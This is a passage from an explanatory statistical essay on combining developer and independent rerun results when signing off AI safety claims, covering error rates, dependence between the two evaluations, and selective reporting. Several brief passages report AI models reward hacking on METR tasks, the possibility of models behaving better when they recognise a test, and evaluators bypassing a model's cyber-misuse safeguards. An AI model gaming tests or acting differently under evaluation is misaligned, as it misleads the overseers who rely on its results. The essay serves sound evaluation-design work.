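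The claim may also be true in the rerun and false in the developer's evaluation. This can happen because outside evaluators sometimes have less time and access than the developer, so their harness may be weaker. The error then comes from a lucky result for the developer. Both rules treat the two p-values alike, so their limits of 2.5% and 3.5% still apply.

A different harness can make a rerun more informative, just as a different design can make a second drug trial more informative, but it also makes the overall error rate less relevant.

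### Which results get a rerun

Outside evaluators can't rerun everything, so they often choose what to rerun after seeing the developer's results. Suppose they rerun only results with a p_o of at most 0.025. If the model is at the limit in the developer's harness, the qualifying p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.025 and average 0.0125. The average conditional error rate under Edgington's method is therefore 0.0354 − 0.0125 = 0.0229, slightly below the two-trials rule's 0.025.

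Other ways of choosing give other averages. The table assumes a model that is exactly at the limit in both evaluations.

| Developer results that get a rerun | Two-trials rule | Edgington |
|---|---|---|
| All with p_o up to 0.0354 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Passes only (p_o up to 0.025) | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Results near the threshold (0.0104 to 0.0354) | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Very strong results only (p_o up to 0.001) | 2.5% | 3.5% |

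Edgington's method compares better with the two-trials rule when evaluators pick borderline results, as they tend to, than when they pick impressive ones. It also does worse when the claim is true in the developer's harness, because p_o is then usually close to zero. If the developer's test has 90% power and evaluators rerun only passes, the method's average error rate is about 3.3%, against 2.5% for the two-trials rule.

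All these percentages are far above the overall rate of 0.0625%. This is expected, because the overall rate counts every unsafe model that a developer tests, including the large majority that fail the first test and never reach an outside evaluator. An institute that sees only models whose developers have reported a pass will sign off about 1 in 40 of the unsafe ones, so it would be misleading for it to give 0.0625% as its own error rate.

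But no matter how evaluators choose from the developers' results, the conditional error rate can't exceed 2.5% under the two-trials rule or 3.5% under Edgington's method, because those are the highest points on the two curves. There is no such limit when the answers are pooled.

Ter Schure and Grünwald (2019), in *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, give an example of how selection affects pooled results. They imagine a field in which no effect is real. A significant positive first study always leads to a second study, a significant negative one never does, and an inconclusive one leads to a second study 10% of the time. A meta-analysis of two studies, tested at the two-sided 5% level, then falsely finds an effect 10% of the time. Under similar rules for continuing, a meta-analysis of five studies does so 53% of the time. They chose these probabilities to make the increase in errors easy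 to see, not to be realistic.

This example differs from publication bias because no one hides a result. If the second study takes place, it is an unbiased sample, but the first study is not, because a lucky first result made the second study more likely. A rule with a separate limit for the second p-value includes a check based only on the unbiased study. A pooled analysis combines both studies without correcting for the selection of the first result.

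This matters for any combined harm rate that an assessor publishes next to the verdict. The combined rate will tend to be too low if evaluators rerun mainly the reassuring results, and too high if they rerun mainly the alarming ones. In *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026) propose wider intervals that remain valid whatever rule, known or unknown, determined which studies took place. Their half-width is about three standard errors instead of two. In seven trials of whether the tuberculosis vaccine BCG protects health workers against COVID-19, the combined hazard ratio (the infection rate with the vaccine divided by the rate without it) was 0.98. The wider interval ran from 0.76 to 1.27, compared with 0.83 to 1.16 for a conventional one.

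Wider intervals make it harder to detect an effect, and ter Schure and colleagues describe a case in which they would be unnecessary. Researchers launched five trials of the drug tecovirimat for mpox independently of one another's results, and further trials were unlikely after the outbreak subsided. An assessor who commits to one rerun of every developer evaluation, whatever the developer finds, is in much the same position and can use ordinary intervals.

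### Designing the rerun after seeing the developer's result

An outside evaluator who knows p_o will probably want to use it when designing the rerun. They may send more requests if the result is borderline, or different prompts if it is puzzling. Statisticians worked out the conditions under which this is valid for adaptive clinical trials, in which researchers look at the results of the first stage before they design the second.

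The main condition is that the second p-value stays valid given the first. *Adaptive Weight Selection for Time‐To‐Event Data Under Non‐Proportional Hazards* states it as a formula, which in the notation used here is

P(p_r ≤ u | p_o = v) ≤ u for all u and v between 0 and 1,

where the probability assumes that the claim is false. Whatever the developer found, an unsafe model must have at most a 1% chance of a p_r of 0.01 or below, at most a 2% chance of 0.02 or below, and so on.

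If this is true, the guarantee still applies however the evaluator redesigns the rerun. After seeing the developer's result p_o, the evaluator can choose any number of requests and any statistical test, and the chance that p_r is at most A(p_o) is still at most A(p_o). Averaged over all possible values of p_o, the chance of a false sign-off is at most the area under the curve, which is still 0.000625. Counts of harmful answers tend to make p_o larger than this calculation assumes, which only lowers the average because neither curve ever rises.

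The evaluator doesn't have to say in advance how the design will depend on p_o. *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* allows researchers to choose the second-stage sample size and tests after looking at all the first-stage data, without setting a rule for the choice beforehand. But before the trial starts, they must specify how they will combine the two p-values. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) adds that researchers must fix the second stage's design and test at the end of the first stage. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) applies the same principles outside medicine.

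Edgington's method fits this framework unchanged. *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials* describes the usual test statistic as the sum of a decreasing function of each p-value, with both functions chosen in advance. For Edgington's method, the functions are −p_o and −p_r. The project stops without sign-off if p_o is above 0.0354, and no developer result is strong enough to make the rerun unnecessary.

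When a trial tests several hypotheses, a common precaution is to divide the allowed error equally among them. Robertson and Jaki (2025), in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule*, instead divide the second trial's allowed error according to the first trial's results. They reanalysed two trials of an eye drop for allergic itching, which compared two strengths of the drug with a control. In one set of six comparisons of eye redness, only one had been significant in the first trial. That comparison therefore got all of the set's allowed error in the second trial, and its adjusted p-value fell from 0.004 to 0.001.

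The other five comparisons got no weight, which did no harm because they could no longer pass the two-trials rule. The reanalysis changed no verdicts, although Robertson and Jaki show that it could have changed one if the numbers had been slightly different. An outside evaluator could do the same with a developer's claims about six kinds of attack, concentrating the rerun's error allowance on the claims that passed the developer's test. The rerun's error rate stays controlled because the weights depend only on the earlier data.

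#### How a rerun's p-value loses its validity

*Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* notes that the condition holds if the p-values from the two stages are independent. An evaluator who reuses the developer's test items can easily break it, because a model that refused a request once will probably refuse it again.

An evaluator can also break the error guarantee without sharing any items, by changing the rerun in response to its early answers. Adding requests because the first batch contained a harmful answer gives an unsafe model a second chance to pass, as it did for the developer that would have extended its test from 368 requests to 555. Knowing the developer's result does no harm here, but the evaluator must not use the rerun's own answers to redesign it unless the original plan allowed for that.

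A subtler problem arises when the evaluator changes the claim that the rerun tests. Suppose the developer's records show that the model is weakest on requests in languages other than English, and the evaluator decides to use only English. The new p-value may be valid for the harm rate in English, but it provides little evidence about the original claim, and adding it to p_o combines evidence about two different claims. The evaluator may choose a larger sample or a stronger harness, provided that a pass would still support the claim the assessor has to judge.

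### Why the rule has to come first

The assessor is free to redesign the rerun once the developer's result is known, but not to change the rule for combining the results. The proof above averages over a single curve, fixed before anyone knew p_o. If the assessor picks a curve to suit the developer's result, the relevant area is the one under whichever of the possible curves is highest at each value of p_o.

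If the assessor can choose only between the two main rules, the overall error rate rises modestly. An assessor who looks at p_o and then adopts the more lenient rule will use Edgington's method when p_o is below 0.0104, the two-trials rule when it is between 0.0104 and 0.025, and Edgington's method again when it is above 0.025. The overall error rate becomes 0.00073, the same as for an assessor who waits for both results and accepts the claim if it passes either rule.

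If the assessor can also choose Fisher's method, the overall error rate rises to 0.0011, or about 1 in 890, and a strong enough developer result again makes the rerun irrelevant. An assessor can also raise the error rate using only the two-trials rule. When the developer narrowly misses, the assessor might raise α just enough to let the result pass, up to a maximum of 0.05, and then hold the rerun to the same level. In Case A this assessor would set α at 0.0268 and might report an error rate of 0.0268², or about 1 in 1,390. The true rate is 1 in 640, because the assessor would have made similar allowances for other near misses.

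Held concedes that having to fix the method in advance may be a practical limitation. This limitation is considerable for AI evaluations, because the developer has often finished its tests before an outside evaluator gets access to the model. The simplest remedy is for an assessor to publish a standing rule for all developers that specifies α, the limit on the harm rate, the maximum number of reruns and how to treat requests lost to technical faults. A developer's result then can't influence the rule, even if the outside evaluator joins late.

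If there was no such policy, the assessor can still keep part of the guarantee by setting the limit for p_r before the rerun starts. Suppose an assessor in Case A already knows that p_o is 0.0268 and announces that the rerun must reach 0.0085. A model that is unsafe in the rerun then has at most a 0.85% chance of passing it, whatever the assessor's reasons for choosing that limit. The assessor can truthfully report this conditional error rate, but not an overall rate of 1 in 1,600. An assessor who also sees p_r before choosing the limit cannot truthfully report either rate.

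## Checking whether the two evaluations are independent

The overall error rate of 1 in 1,600 and the conditional error rates are correct only if an unsafe model that happens to do well in the developer's evaluation is no more likely than otherwise to do well in the rerun. Two evaluations of one model can easily violate this assumption, because the outside evaluator often starts from the developer's prompts, scoring rules and software. But an evaluator who replaces all of these may end up testing a different claim.

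### What the two testers share

Correlated sampling error occurs when the same chance event affects both results, for instance when both testers use a set of requests that happens to be easy to refuse. Each p-value is still valid on its own, and a new set of requests would probably remove the problem. A shared bias pushes both results in the same direction whichever requests the testers draw, as when a grader misses every harmful answer in Portuguese. This makes each p-value too small, which a correction for dependence can't fix.

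| Shared by both testers | Correlated sampling error | Common bias |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Yes, if the claim covers more than those items | If the items are unrepresentative, or the model trained on them |
| Grader | Slight, through a shared sample of human labels | Yes, because it misses the same kinds of harmful answer |
| Harness and budget | Little | Yes, if real users have better ones |
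| Model snapshot | None | Only if the released model differs from it |

The snapshot (the exact version of the model) is the only thing the testers should share, because the claim is about a particular model.

In drug trials, sampling errors are correlated when several treatments share one control group. If the control patients happen to do badly, every treatment looks good. According to *The use of complex clinical trials*, a shared control group lowers the chance of at least one false positive but raises the chance of two or more. Sign-off requires two favourable results, so an assessor has to worry about two false positives occurring together, which sharing makes more likely.

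### Asking the same questions again

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between two things a test score can describe. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the set. An estimate of generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it must allow for the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

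The same distinction applies to harm rates. If an outside evaluator resends the developer's 380 requests, the answers are fresh evidence about how the model treats those requests, but much weaker evidence about how it treats requests that neither evaluator sent, which are the ones that matter after release.

How much weaker depends on why the answers vary. Some variation comes from the items, because a model handles some better than others, and the rest comes from the randomness of each run. The share that comes from the items is called the intraclass correlation. If both testers run the same items once each, it is also the correlation between their average scores. If the testers share only some items, the correlation is

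intraclass correlation × c/√(n_o · n_r),

where c is the number of shared items, n_o the number in the developer's evaluation and n_r the number in the rerun. Geneticists use a similar calculation when two studies recruit some of the same people: *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies* separates the shared participants from those unique to each study.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation by giving models the same questions up to 64 times. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. A correlation of 0.5 between a developer's result and a rerun on the same items is therefore realistic. At that value, the 760 answers from two runs of the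 same 380 items give about as much information about the wider class of items as 507 answers to different items.

The intraclass correlation can be higher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern implies a correlation of about two thirds or more.

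METR runs each task six times, which makes its estimate more precise. But if another evaluator ran the same tasks six times, the two averages would be more strongly correlated than two single runs. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.86, because averaging reduces the randomness of individual runs but not the effect of the choice of tasks, which both evaluators share.

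Evaluations still need repeated runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on four scientific tasks, five times in each of several hundred configurations per task. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. They conclude that reliable comparisons between configurations take about five runs. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of runs, using more items with fewer runs each gives a more precise estimate. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add new items before adding repetitions.

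#### Case B with the same 380 requests

In Case B, both testers get 380 clean answers. A model can have a 1% harm rate in many ways, and how much a repeat evaluation adds depends on which one applies. The table shows the chance that a model with that harm rate passes both evaluations if the outside evaluator reuses the developer's requests.

| How the 1% harm rate arises | Chance of 380 clean answers twice |
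|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer | 0.00048 (1 in 2,100) |
| 2% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest none | 0.0032 (1 in 310) |
| 1% of requests always get a harmful answer, the rest never | 0.022 (1 in 46) |

Reusing the requests does no harm if every request carries the same small risk, but if the model's answers are fixed, the second evaluation only repeats the first. In the middle row, the intraclass correlation is about 0.5 and the error rate is nearly seven times as high as with fresh requests. Neither tester saw a harmful answer, so we can't tell from their data which row applies.

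### What dependence does to the error rates

Correlation has much the same effect on Edgington's method as on the two-trials rule. The next table gives the chance of a false sign-off for a model exactly at the limit in both evaluations, assuming each p-value comes from a normally distributed test statistic (a z-value).

| Correlation between the two z-values | Two-trials rule | Edgington |
|---|---|---|
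| 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.25 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
| 0.75 | 0.0095 | 0.0094 |
| 1 (identical p-values) | 0.025 | 0.0177 |
| Any dependence whatever | at most 0.025 | at most 0.0354 |

At a correlation of 0.5, both rules have error rates seven to eight times the nominal rate, or roughly 1 in 210, so an assessor who expects moderate correlation has no reason to prefer either rule for its error rate. When the p-values are identical, Edgington's method has the lower error rate, because two equal p-values pass it only if each is at most 0.0177.

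The last row needs a proof. The two-trials rule requires both p-values to be at most 0.025, which can't happen more often than either one alone being at most 0.025. For Edgington's method, the bound follows from an old result by Rüschendorf, which Meng later rediscovered. Vovk and Wang explain in *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) that twice the average of several p-values is itself a valid p-value, however the originals depend on one another. With two p-values, twice the average is their sum. The chance that a valid p-value is at most 0.0354 is at most 0.0354, so the chance of a false sign-off is also at most 0.0354.

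The result for two p-values takes only a few lines to derive. Let q be the chance that p_o + p_r is at most b when the model is unsafe in both evaluations.

1. Consider only the occasions when this happens, which are a fraction q of all occasions. The average of p_o over them is at least q/2. Even if they were the q lowest values that p_o can take, those values would be spread evenly between 0 and q.
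2. The same is true of p_r, so the sum averages at least q over these occasions.
3. But on every one of these occasions the sum is at most b, so its average is at most b as well. Therefore q is at most b.

Vovk and Wang note that no factor smaller than 2 would be enough. An error rate of 0.0354 is possible, but only with an unusual dependence in which p_r equals 0.0354 − p_o whenever p_o is below 0.0354. In that range, a slightly worse developer result always goes with a slightly better rerun. Shared test items tend to move both results in the same direction, so the figures for positive correlation are a better guide to how much sharing raises the error rate.

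#### The guarantees that survive

The limits on the partial error rate, 2.5% for the two-trials rule and 3.5% for Edgington's method, hold even if the two evaluations are dependent. If the claim is false in the rerun, sign-off still requires p_r to be below the limit for the method used, and the probability that a valid p-value is that small is no greater than the limit. Dey, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, give the general result that a researcher can use the larger p-value to show that an effect is present in both of two studies, whatever the dependence between them.

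Methods that assume independence do less well. In one simulation, Dey and colleagues tested 10,000 genetic variants in five studies with correlated results and asked which effects were present in at least two. Three existing methods of this kind exceeded the 20% target for false discoveries once the correlation was moderate or large. Dey and colleagues propose an alternative based on e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Their method kept to the target and had nearly 20% more power than the standard method that allows for dependence. The extra power comes from screening out unpromising hypotheses, so it could help an assessor with hundreds of claims but not one with a single claim.

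Correlation between the two evaluations raises the conditional error rate. When the developer's p-value is 0.0104, a model at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing the rerun under either rule if the evaluations are independent, but about an 18% chance if their correlation is 0.5. With the p_o from Case A, the same correlation raises the chance under Edgington's method from 0.85% to about 5%. An institute that mainly reruns impressive results, and uses the developer's items to do so, will therefore pass far more unsafe models than the conditional rates calculated under independence suggest.

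### Errors that a rerun repeats

These bounds all assume that each p-value is valid, so they don't cover a bias that both evaluations share. Larger evaluations can make this problem worse. Suppose the shared grader misses half of all harmful answers, the model's true harm rate is 1%, and reviewers dismiss every false alarm. Both testers then see an apparent harm rate of 0.5%. The model passes the two-trials rule about 2% of the time if each tester sends 380 fresh requests, but about half the time if each sends 2,000, because both testers then have enough data to establish that the apparent rate is below 1%.

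Answer keys can be wrong too. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some agents looked overconfident because correct answers they were sure of had been marked wrong. When the researchers kept only the tasks they had checked, almost every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved. Two evaluators using the original answer key would have agreed on the same wrong results.

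The same can happen with a scoring rule. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes succeeded at METR's tasks by reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed those successes.

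The effect was far larger for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

For a claim that the time horizon is below 50 hours, the result would depend on how cheating is scored. If the developer and the auditor both counted cheating as failure, they would probably both support the claim, and if both counted it as success, they would both reject it. In either case, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. They could use entirely new tasks and still share the same error. New tasks would also not help if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

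### When the tests differ too much

An evaluator can avoid a bias shared by both evaluations by building a new harness, but the two p-values may then relate to different questions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their estimates ran from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. The lowest estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.58) because most benchmarks had only two or three harnesses.

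Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the remaining disagreement comes from the harnesses. A safety claim concerns an absolute score, not a ranking, and Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were even less reliable.

Two evaluations of the same model can reach different verdicts just because they allow it different numbers of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on simulated network attacks, and OpenAI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit. For shorter cyber tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this length rose from roughly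 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

A developer might claim that its model can't reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. A test with 2.5 million tokens would support the claim and one with 50 million would contradict it, without either tester having made a mistake. If both had used the smaller budget, the claim would have appeared to replicate, even though an attacker who could pay for more tokens could have shown it to be false.

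A larger budget doesn't always improve results. AISI found that performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within the usual budget, and it suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, as in programming. In the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, more time helped only if the agent also had enough information about the task or a capable enough model. The information given to the agent affected its results more than the time limit or the size of the model did. Two testers could therefore agree on a token limit and still run different tests because one wrote better instructions.

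Harnesses also matter when testing safeguards. OpenAI says AISI's experts found a way to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, then built a harness that applied it automatically throughout long interactions. A developer that tested the safeguards only with single requests would have measured resistance to a weaker attack.

The two evaluations may also test different snapshots of the model. After AISI had reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessor should not add p-values from different versions, even if the versions have the same name.

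Including the harness and the budget in the claim can solve this problem. For example, two teams can separately test the claim "The model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests, even if an attacker can rephrase each request ten times", each with its own software. Without the condition about rephrasing, the claim is too vague.

An evaluator who suspects that the developer's harness is too weak can also run fresh items in both that harness and a stronger one, and take the larger p-value as p_r. This p-value is valid for the claim that the model is below the limit in both harnesses, by the result that Dey and colleagues give. The evaluator has to choose this procedure before seeing any of the rerun's answers.

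### A checklist before combining the results

An assessor can settle most of these matters before the rerun starts.

1. The outside evaluator uses fresh items from the same task distribution. The easiest way is to build one pool of requests and divide it at random before either test, keeping all requests written from one template on the same side. The developer must not see the evaluator's half. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers can't access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.
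2. The evaluator also repeats a small block of the developer's items and leaves it out of p_r. Different results on this block suggest a mistake in one of the tests. If the model does much worse on the fresh items than on the old ones, the developer may have tuned it to the old ones.
3. The testers grade separately but use the same written definition of a harmful answer. Each needs its own sample of human labels and its own estimate of how many harmful answers its grader misses. Two graders built on the same language model may share its blind spots, so people should read some of the answers in both evaluations.
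4. Both testers document the harness. OpenAI's list includes the reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, number of attempts, tokens, time and cost. It also asks how the evaluators checked for reward hacking and what they did with the cases they found.
5. Both testers record the exact model snapshot, and the developer states whether it is the one it will release.
6. Both publish the results for each item, including how much they varied between runs, as the Princeton researchers recommend to NIST. An assessor can then estimate how strongly shared items would correlate, provided the model fails often enough for a pattern to appear.

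If the evaluator can't get fresh items, the assessor should stop quoting an overall error rate of 1 in 1,600 and rely on the partial rate instead.

Testers who share requests need more clean answers to restore the old rate. With a 1% limit, 368 clean answers in each evaluation are enough if each uses fresh requests. If the testers share requests and 2% of these have an even chance of getting a harmful answer, each tester needs 489. If they share requests and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, each needs 735, and a single evaluation of that size would give the same protection against sampling error. An assessor can't tell from clean results which case applies, so a cautious one would have to ask for 735. Writing another 368 requests, so that the testers share none, will usually be cheaper.

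## Allowing for bias in the developer's result

The developer's p-value, p_o, may be too small even if an outside evaluator draws fresh requests and grades them separately. The error rates so far assume that an unsafe model gives a p_o of at most 0.025 no more than 2.5% of the time. This is no longer true if the developer reports the best of several runs, decides when to stop after looking at the answers, or uses a harness too weak to bring out the model's harmful behaviour. None of these requires dishonesty. For example, an engineer selects a result by restarting an evaluation after a technical fault and keeping whichever run looks right.

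### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer evaluates an unsafe model k times, with independent runs, and reports only the smallest p-value. If the model is exactly at the limit, each run gives a p-value above x with probability 1 − x, so the reported p_o is at most x with probability

1 − (1 − x)^k.

With five runs, the chance of a p_o of at most 0.025 is 11.9% instead of 2.5%. For the two-trials rule, multiplying this chance by the rerun's 0.025 gives the overall error rate. For Edgington's method, the rerun's threshold is b − p_o, where b is 0.0354, and averaging it over the possible values of p_o gives

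b − [1 − (1 − b)^(k + 1)]/(k + 1).

| Runs by the developer, best one reported | Two-trials rule | Edgington |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 20 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| No limit (p_o always near zero) | 0.025 | 0.0354 |

The two columns barely differ until k is very large. Picking the best of k runs makes every small p-value about k times as common. If a rule accepts only small values of p_o and its overall error rate would otherwise be 0.000625, picking the best run multiplies that rate by about k. An assessor therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a different rule.

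If the developer discloses that it reported the best of k runs, an assessor can multiply the reported p-value by k, which is valid even if the runs shared requests. If the developer's 360 clean answers in Case A were the better of two runs, p_o would be 0.054 instead of 0.027, and the claim would fail under both rules. A developer that reports the best of five runs needs 528 clean answers in that run, instead of 368, to pass on its own. If all the runs used fresh requests and the same version of the model, counting every answer from every run is better still.

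There is good evidence that AI developers select results when the rules let them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That gap is unremarkable given margins of error of about 20 points, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit the number of private variants.

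Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, so its results don't show that developers select their safety results the same way. Testing several variants and releasing the best is a sensible way to build a model, but the winning variant's score overstates its performance, and only a new test of that variant can correct this. A rerun does so as long as the evaluator reports the result either way. If three outside evaluators rerun the test and only the best result becomes public, an unsafe model gets a p_r of at most 0.025 about 7% of the time.

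### Late stopping and weak elicitation

A developer that needs 368 clean answers may see one harmful answer and extend the test to 555 requests, where one is allowed. As calculated earlier, this raises the chance of passing a model at the 1% limit to 3.9%. If the developer is willing to continue to 720 requests, where two harmful answers are allowed, the chance rises to 4.9%. If it is willing to continue to 874, where three are allowed, the chance rises to 5.7%. Late stopping is less harmful than reporting the best of five runs, at least with so few extensions. But the developer's report will contain an ordinary-looking p-value below 0.025 at whichever stage it stops, so readers can't detect late stopping without a plan written in advance.

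Weak elicitation means the tester doesn't try hard enough to get the model to show the behaviour in question. The developer in the earlier example made this mistake by sending each request only once. Weak elicitation can do more damage than selection because it doesn't depend on luck. If the model never gives a harmful answer to the developer's mild prompts, 1,000 requests produce a p_o of 0.00004, which is worthless as evidence about how the model responds to people who try harder.

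The rerun is then the only protection. An unsafe model can pass it with a probability up to the partial error rate, which is 2.5% under the two-trials rule and 3.5% under Edgington's method.

### Counting the rerun twice

Held and colleagues propose a weighted version of the sum for original studies that may be biased. The assessor multiplies p_o by a weight w_o and p_r by a larger weight w_r, and accepts the claim if the total is at most some limit b. The accepted points again form a right-angled triangle, now with sides b/w_o and b/w_r and an area of b²/(2 · w_o · w_r). Setting this area equal to α² gives

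b = √(2 · w_o · w_r) · α.

With weights of 1 and 2, b is 2α, so the assessor accepts the claim if

p_o + 2p_r ≤ 0.05.

The combined p-value is (p_o + 2p_r)²/4. A pass requires a p_r of at most 0.025, as under the two-trials rule, but p_o can be as high as 0.05 if p_r is small enough.

| | p_o + 2p_r (limit 0.05) | Combined p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.0316 | 0.00025 | Accept |
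| Case B | 0.0658 | 0.00108 | Refuse |

The verdicts are the same as with equal weights. They would differ if the testers in Case A had swapped roles, so that the developer had 600 clean answers and the outside evaluator had 360. The claim would still pass with the unweighted sum, which would remain 0.0292, but it would fail with the weighted sum, which would be 0.0561 because most of the evidence would come from the developer.

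Researchers chose to replicate an economics experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues that had an original p-value of 0.035. Held and colleagues consider replicating it pointless under the two-trials rule or the unweighted sum, but the weighted rule would have accepted a replication with a p-value of about 0.0075 or less. The actual replication found an effect in the opposite direction, with a p-value of 0.92.

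Despite its purpose, the weighted version gives almost no extra protection when the developer reports only its best run. Its overall error rate is 0.0029 if the developer reports the best of five runs and 0.0093 if it reports the best of twenty, compared with 0.0030 and 0.0101 for the unweighted sum. Both versions have the same overall error rate without selection, and selection multiplies it by nearly the same factor. The weighted version helps more in the worst case, where p_o is near zero but uninformative. An unsafe model then passes at most 1 time in 40, compared with 1 in 28 under the unweighted sum.

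The weighted rule also rejects fewer true claims when the original study is weak and the replication is very large. Held and colleagues put the rule's highest possible chance of overall success at 87.6% when the original study has 80% power and at 52.5% when it has 40% power. Both figures are several points higher than those for the unweighted sum.

### How much weight?

Held and colleagues recommend equal weights when the original study clearly followed the same standards as the replication, and a larger weight for the replication otherwise. They write that how much larger depends on "how much we distrust the original study result", but they give no formula for turning distrust into a number, so an assessor has to look at which results each weight would allow.

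| Weight on the rerun (developer's weight is 1) | Highest p_o that can pass | Highest p_r that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.0125 |

An assessor who distrusts a developer can reasonably accept a weaker result from it and require a stronger one from the rerun, because requiring a small p_o offers little protection if the developer can produce one whether or not the model is safe. As the weight on the rerun grows without limit, the developer's result stops mattering and the rerun has to reach a p-value of 0.000625 by itself, which takes 735 clean answers.

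Only a weight of 2 sets the rerun's limit at exactly the usual 0.025, so it seems the best default. The rerun then never faces an easier test than under the two-trials rule. Equal weights are reasonable if the developer registered its plan, disclosed every run and used the same harness as the evaluator. An assessor could write both options into a standing policy, as long as the choice between them depends on how the developer tested and not on what it found.

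Choosing the weight after seeing p_o raises the error rate. The unweighted sum allows a larger rerun p-value when p_o is below about 0.021, and the weighted sum allows a larger one when p_o is above that. An assessor who always picks the more lenient of the two has an overall error rate of 0.00073 instead of 0.000625. If the assessor can pick any weight from 1 upwards, the rate is about 0.0018, or 1 in 550.

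The precision weights that Pawel and colleagues used for pairs of medical studies suit an analyst who trusts both studies and wants a good estimate. They would be a mistake for sign-off, because a developer that ran a larger test than the outside evaluator would get more weight. If the developer's result had the weight of 2, a rerun with a p-value of 0.05 could pass.

### The sceptical p-value

Held's sceptical p-value also treats the two studies differently. It measures how strongly the rerun conflicts with an imaginary sceptic's doubts. For a safety claim, a bell curve centred on the limit represents those doubts, and it is just narrow enough that the developer's result no longer convinces the sceptic.

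The claim succeeds if the conflict is significant, and the sceptical p-value is the smallest significance level at which that happens. Köppe and colleagues worked out the version centred on a margin, for non-inferiority trials. If z_o and z_r are the numbers of standard errors by which the two results beat the limit, the analyst finds the z, smaller than both, for which

(z_o²/z² − 1) · (z_r²/z² − 1) = c,

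and converts it into a one-sided p-value. Here c is the squared standard error of the developer's result divided by that of the rerun, which is roughly the size of the rerun relative to the developer's evaluation.

In Case A, z_o is 1.93, z_r is 2.82 and c is about 600/360, so z is 1.50 and the sceptical p-value is 0.067. The recalibration by Micheloud and colleagues sets the overall error rate at 0.000625. After it, the combined p-value is about 0.00035 in Case A, which passes, and 0.0011 in Case B, which fails. These figures are approximate, and c is calculated from the numbers of requests because the usual standard error is zero when no answer is harmful.

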